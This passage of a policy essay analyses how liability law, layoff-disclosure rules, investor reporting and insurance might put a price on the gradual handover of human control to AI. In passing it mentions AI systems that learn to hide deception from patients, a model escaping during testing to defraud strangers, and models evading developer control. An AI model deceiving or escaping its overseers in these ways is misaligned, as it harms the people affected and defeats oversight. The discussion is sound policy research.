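extra damages = cost of the catastrophe × (catastrophes expected per accident).

If a $1 trillion catastrophe is a thousandth as likely as a compensable accident, each accident carries $1 billion in punitive damages. Suppose a developer expects two accidents a year, each causing $10 million of ordinary damage. It then expects to pay $20 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages. Its yearly chance of causing the catastrophe is 0.2%, which is an expected loss of $2 billion, so the punitive damages make it pay for the whole risk in advance. A safety measure that halves both risks would save it $1.01 billion a year. Without punitive damages, the same measure would save it $10 million, plus a little for the lower chance of bankruptcy.

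The scheme depends on accidents being common compared with catastrophes. If there were only ten accidents for each catastrophe, the extra payment would be $100 billion, which few companies could afford. Courts would also have to estimate the ratio without any record of AI catastrophes to base it on. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the extra payment in this example is a hundred times the compensation.

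Developers might also prevent the accidents without preventing the catastrophe. If a company trained its systems to avoid only the deception that patients could detect, the lawsuits and the charge would stop, but a system that had learned to hide its deception would be more dangerous than before.

This problem is especially severe for control erosion, which can happen without any accident. If a bank's AI assesses loans correctly, no applicant is injured, so a court has no case in which to award the extra damages. The nearest substitute might be an outage in which the AI fails and nobody on the staff can assess applications. Customers may then lose money, and the failure shows that the bank can no longer take the work back from the AI.

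But outages would be a misleading measure of dependence. Suppose courts added $1 million for each one. A bank whose system failed ten times a year would pay $10 million, and a bank whose system failed once would pay $1 million. Yet the second bank is more likely to have let its loan officers go, because it rarely needs them. The charge would therefore fall as dependence grew. Courts could raise the amount per outage to compensate, but they would have no data for setting it.

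### Dividing one harm among many firms

Courts have sometimes held firms liable without knowing which of them caused an injury. The best-known case is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and Judith Sindell couldn't identify the one whose product her mother had taken. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share of sales unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. A company with 20% of the market would owe $200,000 of a $1 million judgment.

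*Market-share liability* could divide the cost of control erosion among firms if someone could count the decisions each firm had delegated. In the example of ten thousand equal-sized firms and $5 billion of yearly harm, each firm would owe $500,000 a year, which is what its own step cost the public. If every firm doubled its delegation, the total harm would rise and each firm's bill would rise with it, unlike the Basel score for banks.

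A court that divides the total harm equally would charge firms too little, however, if each new automated firm erodes control more than the one before. Suppose doubling the number of automated firms quadruples the harm. With ten thousand firms, the average harm per firm is still $500,000, but the last firm to automate adds about $1 million and would pay for only half of that. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence to reinforce each other, which makes accelerating harm more plausible than a steady one cent per firm.

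Sindell also had two advantages that a citizen would lack. The companies sold essentially the same drug, so market share was a reasonable guide to how many injuries each had caused. She also had an illness that every court recognises as damage. Market-share liability only divides compensation among firms, so a court must first accept that the claimant has suffered damage.

Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the whole judgment from any responsible firm. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor one 98%. The victim can recover $99,000 from the rich defendant. The EU directive allows this when several firms are liable for the same damage. Joint and several liability protects victims well, but it would charge firms erratically for control erosion, because one firm could face the full $5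 billion for a $500,000 contribution. That firm might recover most of the money from the others, but only by pursuing thousands of them. The amount a firm paid would depend more on whom the claimant chose to sue than on how much the firm had automated.

*Public nuisance* comes closer to covering the missing kind of damage. It lets governments sue over an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or clean water, without having to prove a personal injury. Courts can also order defendants to repair the problem. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million towards dealing with lead paint in Californian homes, after state courts held them liable for promoting it. A similar order over control erosion might make firms pay to train people who could take the work back. That would do more good than sending each citizen $100, which wouldn't restore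 their influence.

But a court would first have to recognise a public right to human influence over the economy, and judges have resisted smaller steps. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, refusing to extend public nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. AI systems that replace loan officers are generally lawful products too, and their harm is much harder to demonstrate than addiction.

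### How jurors move the blame

Even when an AI system injures one identifiable person, the company behind it may not pay its full share. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study that asked 199 Americans, recruited online, to act as jurors. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business data.

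In the first round, participants divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that offered the AI and the AI itself. (The study calls that company the deployer, though under EU law it would usually be the provider.) The researchers then told participants that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide fault again. In the third round, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money.

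About a third of participants (69 of the 190 who passed the checks in both cases) put some blame on the AI at least once. Of all 389 valid verdicts, 97 assigned some blame to the AI. When participants could no longer blame the AI, they shifted at least part of its share to the victim or the user in 71 of those 97 verdicts (73%). The extra blame went to the user but not the victim in 31 verdicts, to the victim but not the user in 23, and to both in 17.

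Some of that shift is arithmetic, because the other percentages have to rise when one party drops out. Nguyen and colleagues therefore checked whether the victim's and user's percentages had risen more than proportionally. They had in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

One participant's answers in the manuscript case show what is at stake:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
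| Second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |
| If the company had absorbed the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |

If each party paid only for its own fault in a $100,000 loss, the company would owe $30,000 instead of $55,000. Victims who share the blame lose even more in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, where, as Haykel notes, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. The users in these cases resemble the overseers Elish described, who were close to the failure and easy to blame.

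The third round tested whether jurors would change their findings to help victims once they knew about all-or-nothing rules like these. They rarely did. When participants had learned of such a rule, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed its threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless AI companies and users jointly liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay.

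The results are useful but limited, because participants read short summaries and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate. Whether shifting the AI's share to someone else is a mistake also depends on who ought to answer for the AI. In two of the four cases, the researchers gave the company no causal role, so participants who moved the AI's share to the user may have been right.

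### The case against relying on lawsuits

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that tort law is a poor way to govern the companies that develop the most advanced AI. He mainly objects to holding them liable for what customers do with it. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody expects an electricity supplier to pay for its customers' computer crimes. Ball thinks AI will become just as basic to society, so making developers liable for every misuse would make them pay for the harms of civilisation in general. He accepts liability for a developer's own accidents, such as a model that escapes during testing and defrauds strangers. Something similar happened at Hugging Face a year later.

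His argument applies even more strongly to control erosion, where customers don't misuse anything and a developer would be paying for thousands of clients' ordinary business decisions. Supporters of liability could reply that a charge can work without falling on the guilty party. Governments collect fuel tax from suppliers, for example, who pass it on to drivers. But a charge that applies regardless of fault, defect or injury is in effect a tax, and a legislature can set a tax more openly than a jury can.

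The comparison with telephones is weaker for ordinary misuse, because AI developers can train models to refuse requests and can often monitor how customers use them, while a phone company can't easily stop fraudulent calls. Haykel argues that developers are often better placed than anyone else to prevent harm cheaply, because they control the design and safety measures.

Ball also doubts that lawsuits send a clear signal. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, awards for similar injuries differ widely, and claimants tend to sue the richest company involved. Only about half of the money reaches victims, compared with about 85% in the US programme for vaccine injuries. He worries that untrained jurors would set the first safety standards for AI, and that one bad ruling could set the industry back by more than a month.

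The share of the money that reaches victims affects compensation but not deterrence, because the firm pays the full amount whoever receives it. Unpredictable awards are less of a problem than they seem if they are about right on average, because a large company can plan for the average. Suing the richest company is a bigger problem, because what a firm pays then depends on its wealth instead of its conduct.

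Ball would let private bodies, licensed by the government, certify developers' safety practices. Certification would protect developers from claims over customers' misuse unless the developers had behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Haykel objects to the similar scheme in SB 813 because certifiers that depend on developers for income may compete to be lenient, and the riskiest developers may not apply. To deter such leniency, Ball would let the government revoke a lax certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from all its clients at once. Certifiers in both schemes would look mainly for risks of injury and property damage, so neither scheme would cover control erosion.

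Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that judges can adapt general tort rules on fraud and injury to AI case by case, while special statutes tend to go out of date and favour the large companies that help to shape them. That may be true of harms that reach a court, but judges can't adapt the law to the erosion of control if no one has a claim to bring.

Strict liability could even make control erosion worse. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that it might push AI companies to move into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a bank's mistakes with its model may prefer to do the lending itself to control the risk. That would concentrate decisions in fewer companies.

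### Firms that cannot pay

A court can't collect more than a firm owns. Suppose a start-up with $20 million has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $200,000. It wouldn't spend $1 million to remove the risk, even though that would prevent $10 million of expected harm. A company that would already go bankrupt in the worst case also has no financial reason to care if the damage becomes ten times larger.

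Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points to a more extreme gap in liability, where an AI agent has no owner and its victims have no company to sue.

When one defendant can't pay its share of the damages, courts can make the solvent defendants cover it. In a Californian case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, two defendants at 10% and 40% fault had to bear 20% and 80% of the loss after another party couldn't pay. This protects the victim but charges careful firms for the conduct of bankrupt ones. Lawmakers could also require AI companies to insure their liability, as Weil suggests.

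For control erosion, time is a bigger obstacle than money. Most firms could afford $500,000, but many may have closed or merged before anyone can show that the public has lost control. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that private compensation works best when victims are easy to identify and their losses easy to measure. Harms that build up slowly across many countries, as environmental damage does, are much harder to handle. Tran considers pooled funds that pay victims without a lawsuit, but expects rivalry between governments to hinder any international version. A national fund could at least collect money from firms while they still exist. If it charged them for each decision they delegated, it would in effect be an automation tax.

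### Liability can favour automation

Liability for ordinary mistakes also affects whether firms keep people in charge. An employer generally has to pay for its employees' careless mistakes at work. If it can escape paying when AI makes the same mistakes, it has a reason to replace those employees with AI. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that treating AI agents like employees in this respect might discourage some layoffs.

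Suppose a loan officer's mistakes cost applicants an average of €3 per application, and an AI's mistakes would cost them the same. If the law makes the bank pay for the officer's mistakes, but applicants can't prove a claim against the bank for the AI's, the bank saves an average of €3 per application by switching to the AI. Making the bank equally liable for both kinds of mistakes removes that saving.

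But if the AI makes a third as many mistakes, equal liability costs the bank €3 for each application that a person handles and €1 for each that the AI handles. That €2 difference gives the bank more reason to automate than it would have if nobody could sue. As AI becomes more accurate, full liability adds less to the cost of using it, while the bank still pays for every mistake its remaining loan officers make.

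## Do disclosure duties produce information that anyone can act on?

Unlike a lawsuit, a disclosure duty doesn't require a victim. For example, a legislature can make a bank report how many loan officers it has replaced with AI even if every applicant got a fair decision. Reporting costs the bank very little, so any substantial cost has to come from how people respond to the report.

### From a fact to a cost

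Four things must happen before a disclosure costs the bank anything. The bank has to record that AI replaced the officers, and then report it truthfully. Someone has to compare its figures with those of other banks. Customers or investors then have to move their money because of what they learned. If each step happens half the time, all four happen in one case in sixteen, so a customer reaction that would cost the bank $100,000 has an expected cost of $6,250.

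The US Toxics Release Inventory shows that all four steps can work, even for a harm that falls on strangers. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release. James Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the first published data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

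Every factory in the inventory reported in the same unit, and investors could expect pollution to lead to clean-up orders and lawsuits. A bank that reports replacing its loan officers with AI faces no such orders or lawsuits, so investors have no similar reason to sell.

Truthful reporting is also harder to secure when disclosure works well. Suppose a firm expects to lose L in business if it admits that AI caused a layoff. If it denies this, it has a probability p of being caught and paying a fine F. A firm that cares only about money tells the truth only if

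L < pF.

With a 1% chance of being caught and a fine of $30,000, the expected fine (pF) is $300. A firm therefore has a reason to lie whenever the public reaction to an honest disclosure would cost it more than $300. The reason for a layoff may be recorded only in a few managers' emails, which makes it harder to check than chimney emissions, which an inspector can measure.

### New York's empty checkbox

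New York was the first state to ask about automation in layoff notices. American employers above a certain size must warn workers and the government before a mass layoff, under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more data through these notices, and since March its form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology.

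More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed a layoff to AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They cited economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation.

Employers are much more willing to mention AI in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that, by the firm's count, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. The figure was 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

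The two records don't cover the same layoffs. Challenger's figures are national and include plans that may take years to carry out. In November 2026, for example, Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Most of New York's first year also fell in 2025, when AI was a less common explanation for layoffs. Employers announced 1,170,821 cuts in the first eleven months of that year, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, and attributed 4.7% of them to AI.

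If 4.7% of the 160 companies had ticked the box, New York would have received seven or eight ticks. If each company had independently had a 4.7% chance of ticking it, the probability of no ticks would be about one in 2,000. But a few large companies may account for most of the jobs, so the share of companies could be much lower than 4.7%. At 2%, the probability of no ticks would be 4%, and at 1% it would be 20%.

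AI may therefore have displaced few workers in New York, and national data give this some support. Unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so the cuts attributed to AI are less than 1% of the total. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also casts doubt on whether labour data support employers' explanation.

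AI's share of announced job cuts grew partly because other cuts fell. Government cuts were down 92% from 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been 12% instead of 21%.

Still, low displacement doesn't easily explain why no firm reported automation as a factor. The form asks only whether automation of any kind *contributed*. It would be surprising if no new software or warehouse machine had played even a small part in any of more than 160 layoffs.

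Vague wording is a more likely explanation. National Law Review points out that New York never changed the underlying statute, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation and whether it must be the sole cause or can be one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer Giella interviewed, expects that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

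Reputation probably matters too, but its effect depends on the audience. Telling shareholders that AI lets the company manage with fewer people makes a chief executive sound more efficient than blaming weak sales does. Citing AI on a government form brings the company no benefit and gives unions and journalists something to quote. Since most layoffs have several causes, a company can emphasise AI to investors and "economic conditions" to the state without plainly lying to either. The Challenger count may therefore be too high and New York's too low.

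The question on New York's layoff notice form is unclear, and companies face no obvious penalty for leaving the box empty, so the state could have received 160 forms with the box blank whether AI had displaced many workers or hardly any. Lawmakers therefore can't use the result to estimate displacement. The form also doesn't cover companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave, because they don't have to file a layoff notice.

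### How newer laws ask the question

Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to get better answers by asking for more detail or by asking more employers.

| Measure | Who reports | What they report | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff form, since March 2025 | Employers planning a mass layoff | Whether automation contributed, and which technology | The state |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15, since October 2026 | Employers planning a mass layoff | Whether the cuts are connected to AI or other new technology | The state |
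| California SB 951, signed September 2026 | Sites with at least 75 workers, for 50 or more layoffs in 30 days, a closure or a distant move | Jobs lost, tasks automated and type of AI, if AI was a substantial cause | Workers, officials and, in summary, the public |
| New York AI Labor Information Act, passed June 2026 | Listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees | Yearly figures on jobs and hours lost or gained, unfilled posts and human oversight | The public, as totals only |
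| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill | Companies and federal agencies | AI-related layoffs | The public, in a report |

California's law is the most specific about layoffs. The California Assembly noted in a committee analysis of an earlier version that policymakers had no reliable data on AI's role in layoffs and hiring freezes. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), covers layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation that replaces jobs. Employers must state how many jobs they are cutting for this reason, in which occupations and places, and which tasks the technology will take over. The state must publish summaries of the notices and a quarterly total.

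These details would help someone compare employers. But "substantial" is a stricter test than New York's "contributed", and the law doesn't define it. An employer that attributes 30% of a layoff to AI could decide that this isn't substantial. An employer can also lay off 45 people in January and 45 in March without filing a notice under this law.

Any penalty for omitting the AI statement would be small. The law firm Littler notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* that the penalties haven't changed, and the civil penalty is at most $500 a day. If a missing AI statement counted as a violation for the whole 60-day notice period, the employer would owe up to $30,000, or $600 for each worker in a layoff of 50. The law doesn't provide for audits of the reasons employers give.

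Legislators dropped stronger provisions as the bill advanced. Summaries in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that an early version required 90 days' notice and let displaced workers bid first for other jobs with the same employer. Employers would also have had to tell the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation, which would have revealed hiring cuts that layoff notices miss. The final law replaces that duty with a state report on hiring, due by January 2028. The report must contain "one or more" of four listed items, so a summary of existing research would be enough.

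Giella says the law starts in July 2027, but the enacted text sets no date, and California laws without one normally take effect on 1 January. The state's employment department had warned that changes to its computer systems might interfere with a January 2027 start for an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 951* (2026). The department estimated that running that version would cost $1.8 million at first and at least $400,000 a year afterwards, which is cheap for a statewide data source.

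Connecticut's law also requires employers to tell job applicants when AI is involved in hiring. Governor Ned Lamont signed it in June 2026 and it took effect in October, so there is not yet a year of results, as there is for New York.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would come closest to recording control erosion. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists what employers would have to report, including the human oversight of their AI systems and the posts they chose not to refill because of AI. A bank that replaced its loan officers with AI as they retired would have to report it, even if it had laid nobody off.

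But the labour department would publish the results only by industry, region and size of business. A legislator could see that banks were losing loan officers, but a customer couldn't find out which banks still employed them. Publishing only totals should make employers report more honestly, since customers couldn't use the figures to boycott a particular firm. It also removes the threat that would make employers change their behaviour. The government could still use the totals to help set the rate of an automation tax.

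The Act passed the Senate by 38 votes to 22 and the Assembly by 105 to 35, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Senator George Borrello, who voted against it, objected to its fine of $500 a day for companies that don't report. He also asked whether using ChatGPT to make an advertisement, instead of hiring someone, would count as an effect of AI. The question is fair, because the employer would have to guess whether it would otherwise have hired anyone. The fine wouldn't prevent wrong guesses, since a company could avoid it by reporting all zeros.

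Hochul had not signed the Act when the local news site Fingerlakes1.com published *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) in early September. Giella's December survey of state laws doesn't include it. On 20 November Hochul vetoed another AI disclosure bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users about possible errors. She said it was too broad and might conflict with free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had lobbied against the bill (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

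The federal Clarity Act, which Congress has not passed, would make figures from different states comparable. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026.

Another New York bill from 2026, the automation displacement protection act, would attach a cost to disclosure. According to National Law Review, employers with at least 50 full-time workers would have to describe the tasks they plan to automate and name the AI supplier. Affected workers would then get 90 days of continued employment or equivalent pay, or a place in a retraining programme. For a worker earning $60,000 a year, 90 days' pay is about $15,000. This adds a charge for every worker replaced, which a notice alone does not, but an employer that saves most of a $60,000 salary every year would probably pay it.

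### Why "material to investors" leaves out the public

Listed companies already have to disclose their risks to investors, which in the United States they do mainly in the "risk factors" section of their annual reports. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about the company's response. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk, up from 12% two years earlier. They cited reputational damage most often.

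The risks that companies disclose are risks *to* the company, because the law requires nothing else. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is *material* if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it added that the materiality of an event that may not happen depends on how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company.

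Suppose a bank hands twenty departments to AI, and the public loses $500,000 worth of influence a year for each one (an invented figure), or $10 million in total. If the bank thinks there is a 1% chance that a new law will make it pay for this loss, its expected cost is $100,000 a year. A bank that earns $1 billion can reasonably leave that out of its report. If all ten thousand firms in the earlier example reason the same way, none of them discloses any part of the $5 billion the public loses each year.

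An investor who owns shares in the whole market has more reason to care. A pension fund that held all the firms in the layoff trap would lose money when each firm's automation reduced its rivals' sales, so it might want them all to automate less. But the fund would count only harms that lower its returns, and people's loss of influence might not lower them.

The European Union's sustainability reporting rules go further. They use *double materiality*, which means a company must also report its significant effects on people and the environment, even if these cost it nothing. In principle this could cover control erosion. But the reporting standards have no topic for AI or delegated decisions, and lawmakers have since restricted the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million.

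Legislators can also name a harm and require companies to report it to investors whether or not it is material. The US Congress did this for mine safety in 2010, although a government website already listed each mine's violations. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) found that safety citations then fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the affected mines. Reporting already public information to investors seems to have changed managers' behavior. But inspectors had already counted the mines' violations, and nobody has kept a similar count for decisions delegated to AI.

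### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic gave an unusually full account of AI's dangers in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

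Some of the warnings describe structural harm. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that AI used at scale could concentrate power and wealth in ways that harm society. Anthropic also told investors that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so it could lose track of what happens in its own operations. Anthropic disclosed this risk, a form of control erosion inside a single firm, because it could damage the firm.

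Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the filing's whole risk section presents harms such as job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power as possible costs to Anthropic. Before the filing, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic would also list public hostility to AI companies as a key risk factor. Investors would learn from such a disclosure that public anger may cost the company money, but not whether the anger is justified.

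Chakravorti found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability that comes from leaving work to a machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of deskilling among Polish doctors who had become used to AI assistance in colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the AI was introduced. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed.

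Commentators disagree about how candid Anthropic's prospectus is. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company downplays the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats keeping AI aligned with human intentions as a fairly ordinary problem. Mills is comparing Anthropic with other companies, and Mowshowitz is judging the prospectus against how serious he thinks the danger is, so both could be right.

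The length of a prospectus's risk warnings is a poor guide to the company's candour. Warnings help to protect a company from investors who later say it hid a risk, so lawyers have good reason to add more. But Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that people may use its public comments about AI risk against it in court, which gives a company some reason to be less open outside the prospectus.

Unlike most companies, Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. It tells investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware requires it to report on this at least every two years, but the report goes to stockholders, and only those with a large enough holding can sue over the balance. A citizen who has lost influence therefore has no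 way to enforce the duty.

Chakravorti suggests a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would cover harms to everyone else. Anthropic would have to say who checks its AI's work, and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He would draw on a register he built with Oxfam, which has 103 entries from investigations, court cases, news coverage and technical reports. The statement would put useful facts about oversight in one place. But to cover control erosion, the banks and other firms that use Anthropic's models would have to provide statements too. The register is also limited to harms that someone has already noticed and documented.

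### What moves share prices

Investors respond to news about AI when it affects profits. In February 2023, Google's parent company Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. That May, the homework-help company Chegg told investors that it was losing new customers to ChatGPT, and its shares fell by almost half. Anthropic's implied value on prediction markets fell by about 4% after the company reported slower revenue growth, according to Mowshowitz.

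None of these losses was a penalty for structural harm. Anyone who watched the advertisement could see Alphabet's error, and a competitor hurt Chegg. Shen's study of share returns couldn't test overreliance on AI or the loss of human agency.

Evidence on how investors react when companies adopt AI is mixed. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Investment on Firm Value* (Lui, Lee and Ngai, 2022) studied 62 listed US companies that announced investments in AI. The companies' shares fell by an average of 1.77% on the day of the announcement, and fell more at companies with weak information technology or low credit ratings. This suggests that investors doubted the companies could use AI profitably, not that they objected to its effects on society.

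Investors have sometimes rewarded companies for replacing people. When the payments company Block announced in February 2026 that it would cut nearly half its staff and credited AI, its shares rose sharply. Block published its financial results at the same time, so the layoffs may not explain the whole rise. But if investors expect automation to raise profits, a law requiring companies to disclose it could act as a small subsidy by lowering the cost of capital for those that automate most.

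Some customers would probably pay more to use a bank where a person decides on loans, just as some pay more for free-range eggs. But they would need a label they could trust and compare across banks, and each would still bear the full extra cost while the benefit was spread across the public.

### Safety reports on the most advanced models

Several governments also require or encourage developers of the most advanced AI models to report on safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a danger such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that evades its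 developer's control.

That definition leaves out control erosion almost entirely. The $5 billion annual loss in the invented example isn't property damage, and no single incident causes it. One provision of SB 53 comes closer, requiring large developers to regularly summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This might cover a company that lets AI do its safety research. New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

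The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. Companies that sign it must assess four specified dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, so it doesn't cover a society losing influence to models that would all shut down on command. But companies must also look for other risks to society as a whole, such as risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power. A regulator could ask a developer about control erosion under that heading. However, the developer would have to report on its own model's contribution, and customers and investors may see only a summary because the full reports go to the EU's AI Office.

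Outside auditors could make such reports more truthful. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027. If those standards covered usage records, auditors could check how much work customers delegate to each company's models. But the accord covers only the companies that supply AI, not the thousands of firms that decide how to use it.

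## Can insurance put a price on structural harm?

An insurer that covers an AI system's mistakes loses money if it misjudges the risk. It therefore has a better reason than most customers or shareholders to find out how a firm uses AI, and it can charge the firm every year even if nobody sues.

### How an insurer sets its price

According to the Geneva Association (2025), an insurance think tank, a premium should cover the insurer's expected losses and its costs, with an extra margin when the risk is uncertain:

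premium = expected payout + running costs + margin for uncertainty.

Suppose the bank in the earlier examples insures itself against claims from its 100,000 loan applicants a year. As before, loan officers' mistakes cost applicants an average of €3 per application, and the AI's mistakes cost them €1. The law makes the bank pay for both. The running costs and margins in the table are also invented.

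| | Loan officers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payout | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| Running costs | €60,000 | €20,000 |
| Margin for uncertainty | €15,000 | €50,000 |
| Premium | €375,000 | €170,000 |

The insurer adds a larger margin for the AI because there are few past claims to learn from, but the AI is still much cheaper to insure. The bank would save on insurance by keeping its loan officers only if the margin exceeded €255,000, more than two and a half times the expected payout.

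Insurers also influence firms by setting conditions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the best-known American example, fire safety, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it became one of the main drafters of the country's model fire and building codes. A code has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it. Nearly all of them do, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices to match. A building owner who ignores the code may not get fire insurance.

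### Harm that never becomes a claim

Fire insurers care about wiring and exits because fires lead to claims they must pay. Courts don't award damages for a loss of collective influence, so insurers expect no claims for it and don't add it to the premium. In the earlier example, each department that a firm handed to AI cost the public $500,000 a year. The firm's premium would be the same whether that cost were zero or $50 million.

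The same applies when insurers require human oversight. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) advises them to require safeguards of this kind, but an insurer gains only if the oversight prevents claims. Suppose an AI's mistakes cost an average of €1 per loan application. A six-minute review that catches 90% of them would prevent €0.90 of claims per application but cost the bank €4, so a rival insurer could win the bank's business by dropping the requirement. In a hospital where the AI's mistakes cost an average of €20 per patient, the same review would prevent €18 of claims, far more than it costs. Insurance therefore tends to keep human reviewers where mistakes are expensive, which may not be where the public most needs influence.

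Insurance can also speed up the removal of people from work that AI agents do. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, treat routine human review as a limit on what firms gain from automation. They propose pricing and insuring the risk of each task an AI agent performs, so that firms can accept occasional failures. Similarly, CSIS reports that four Chinese agencies issued joint guidelines in March 2026 that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance, in order to speed up AI adoption.

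### A thousand firms and one model

Insurance works best when policyholders' losses are independent. Suppose a thousand firms each face a 1% chance a year that their AI will fail and cost them $1 million. If each uses a different model and the failures are unrelated, about ten firms will claim in a typical year. Total claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500.

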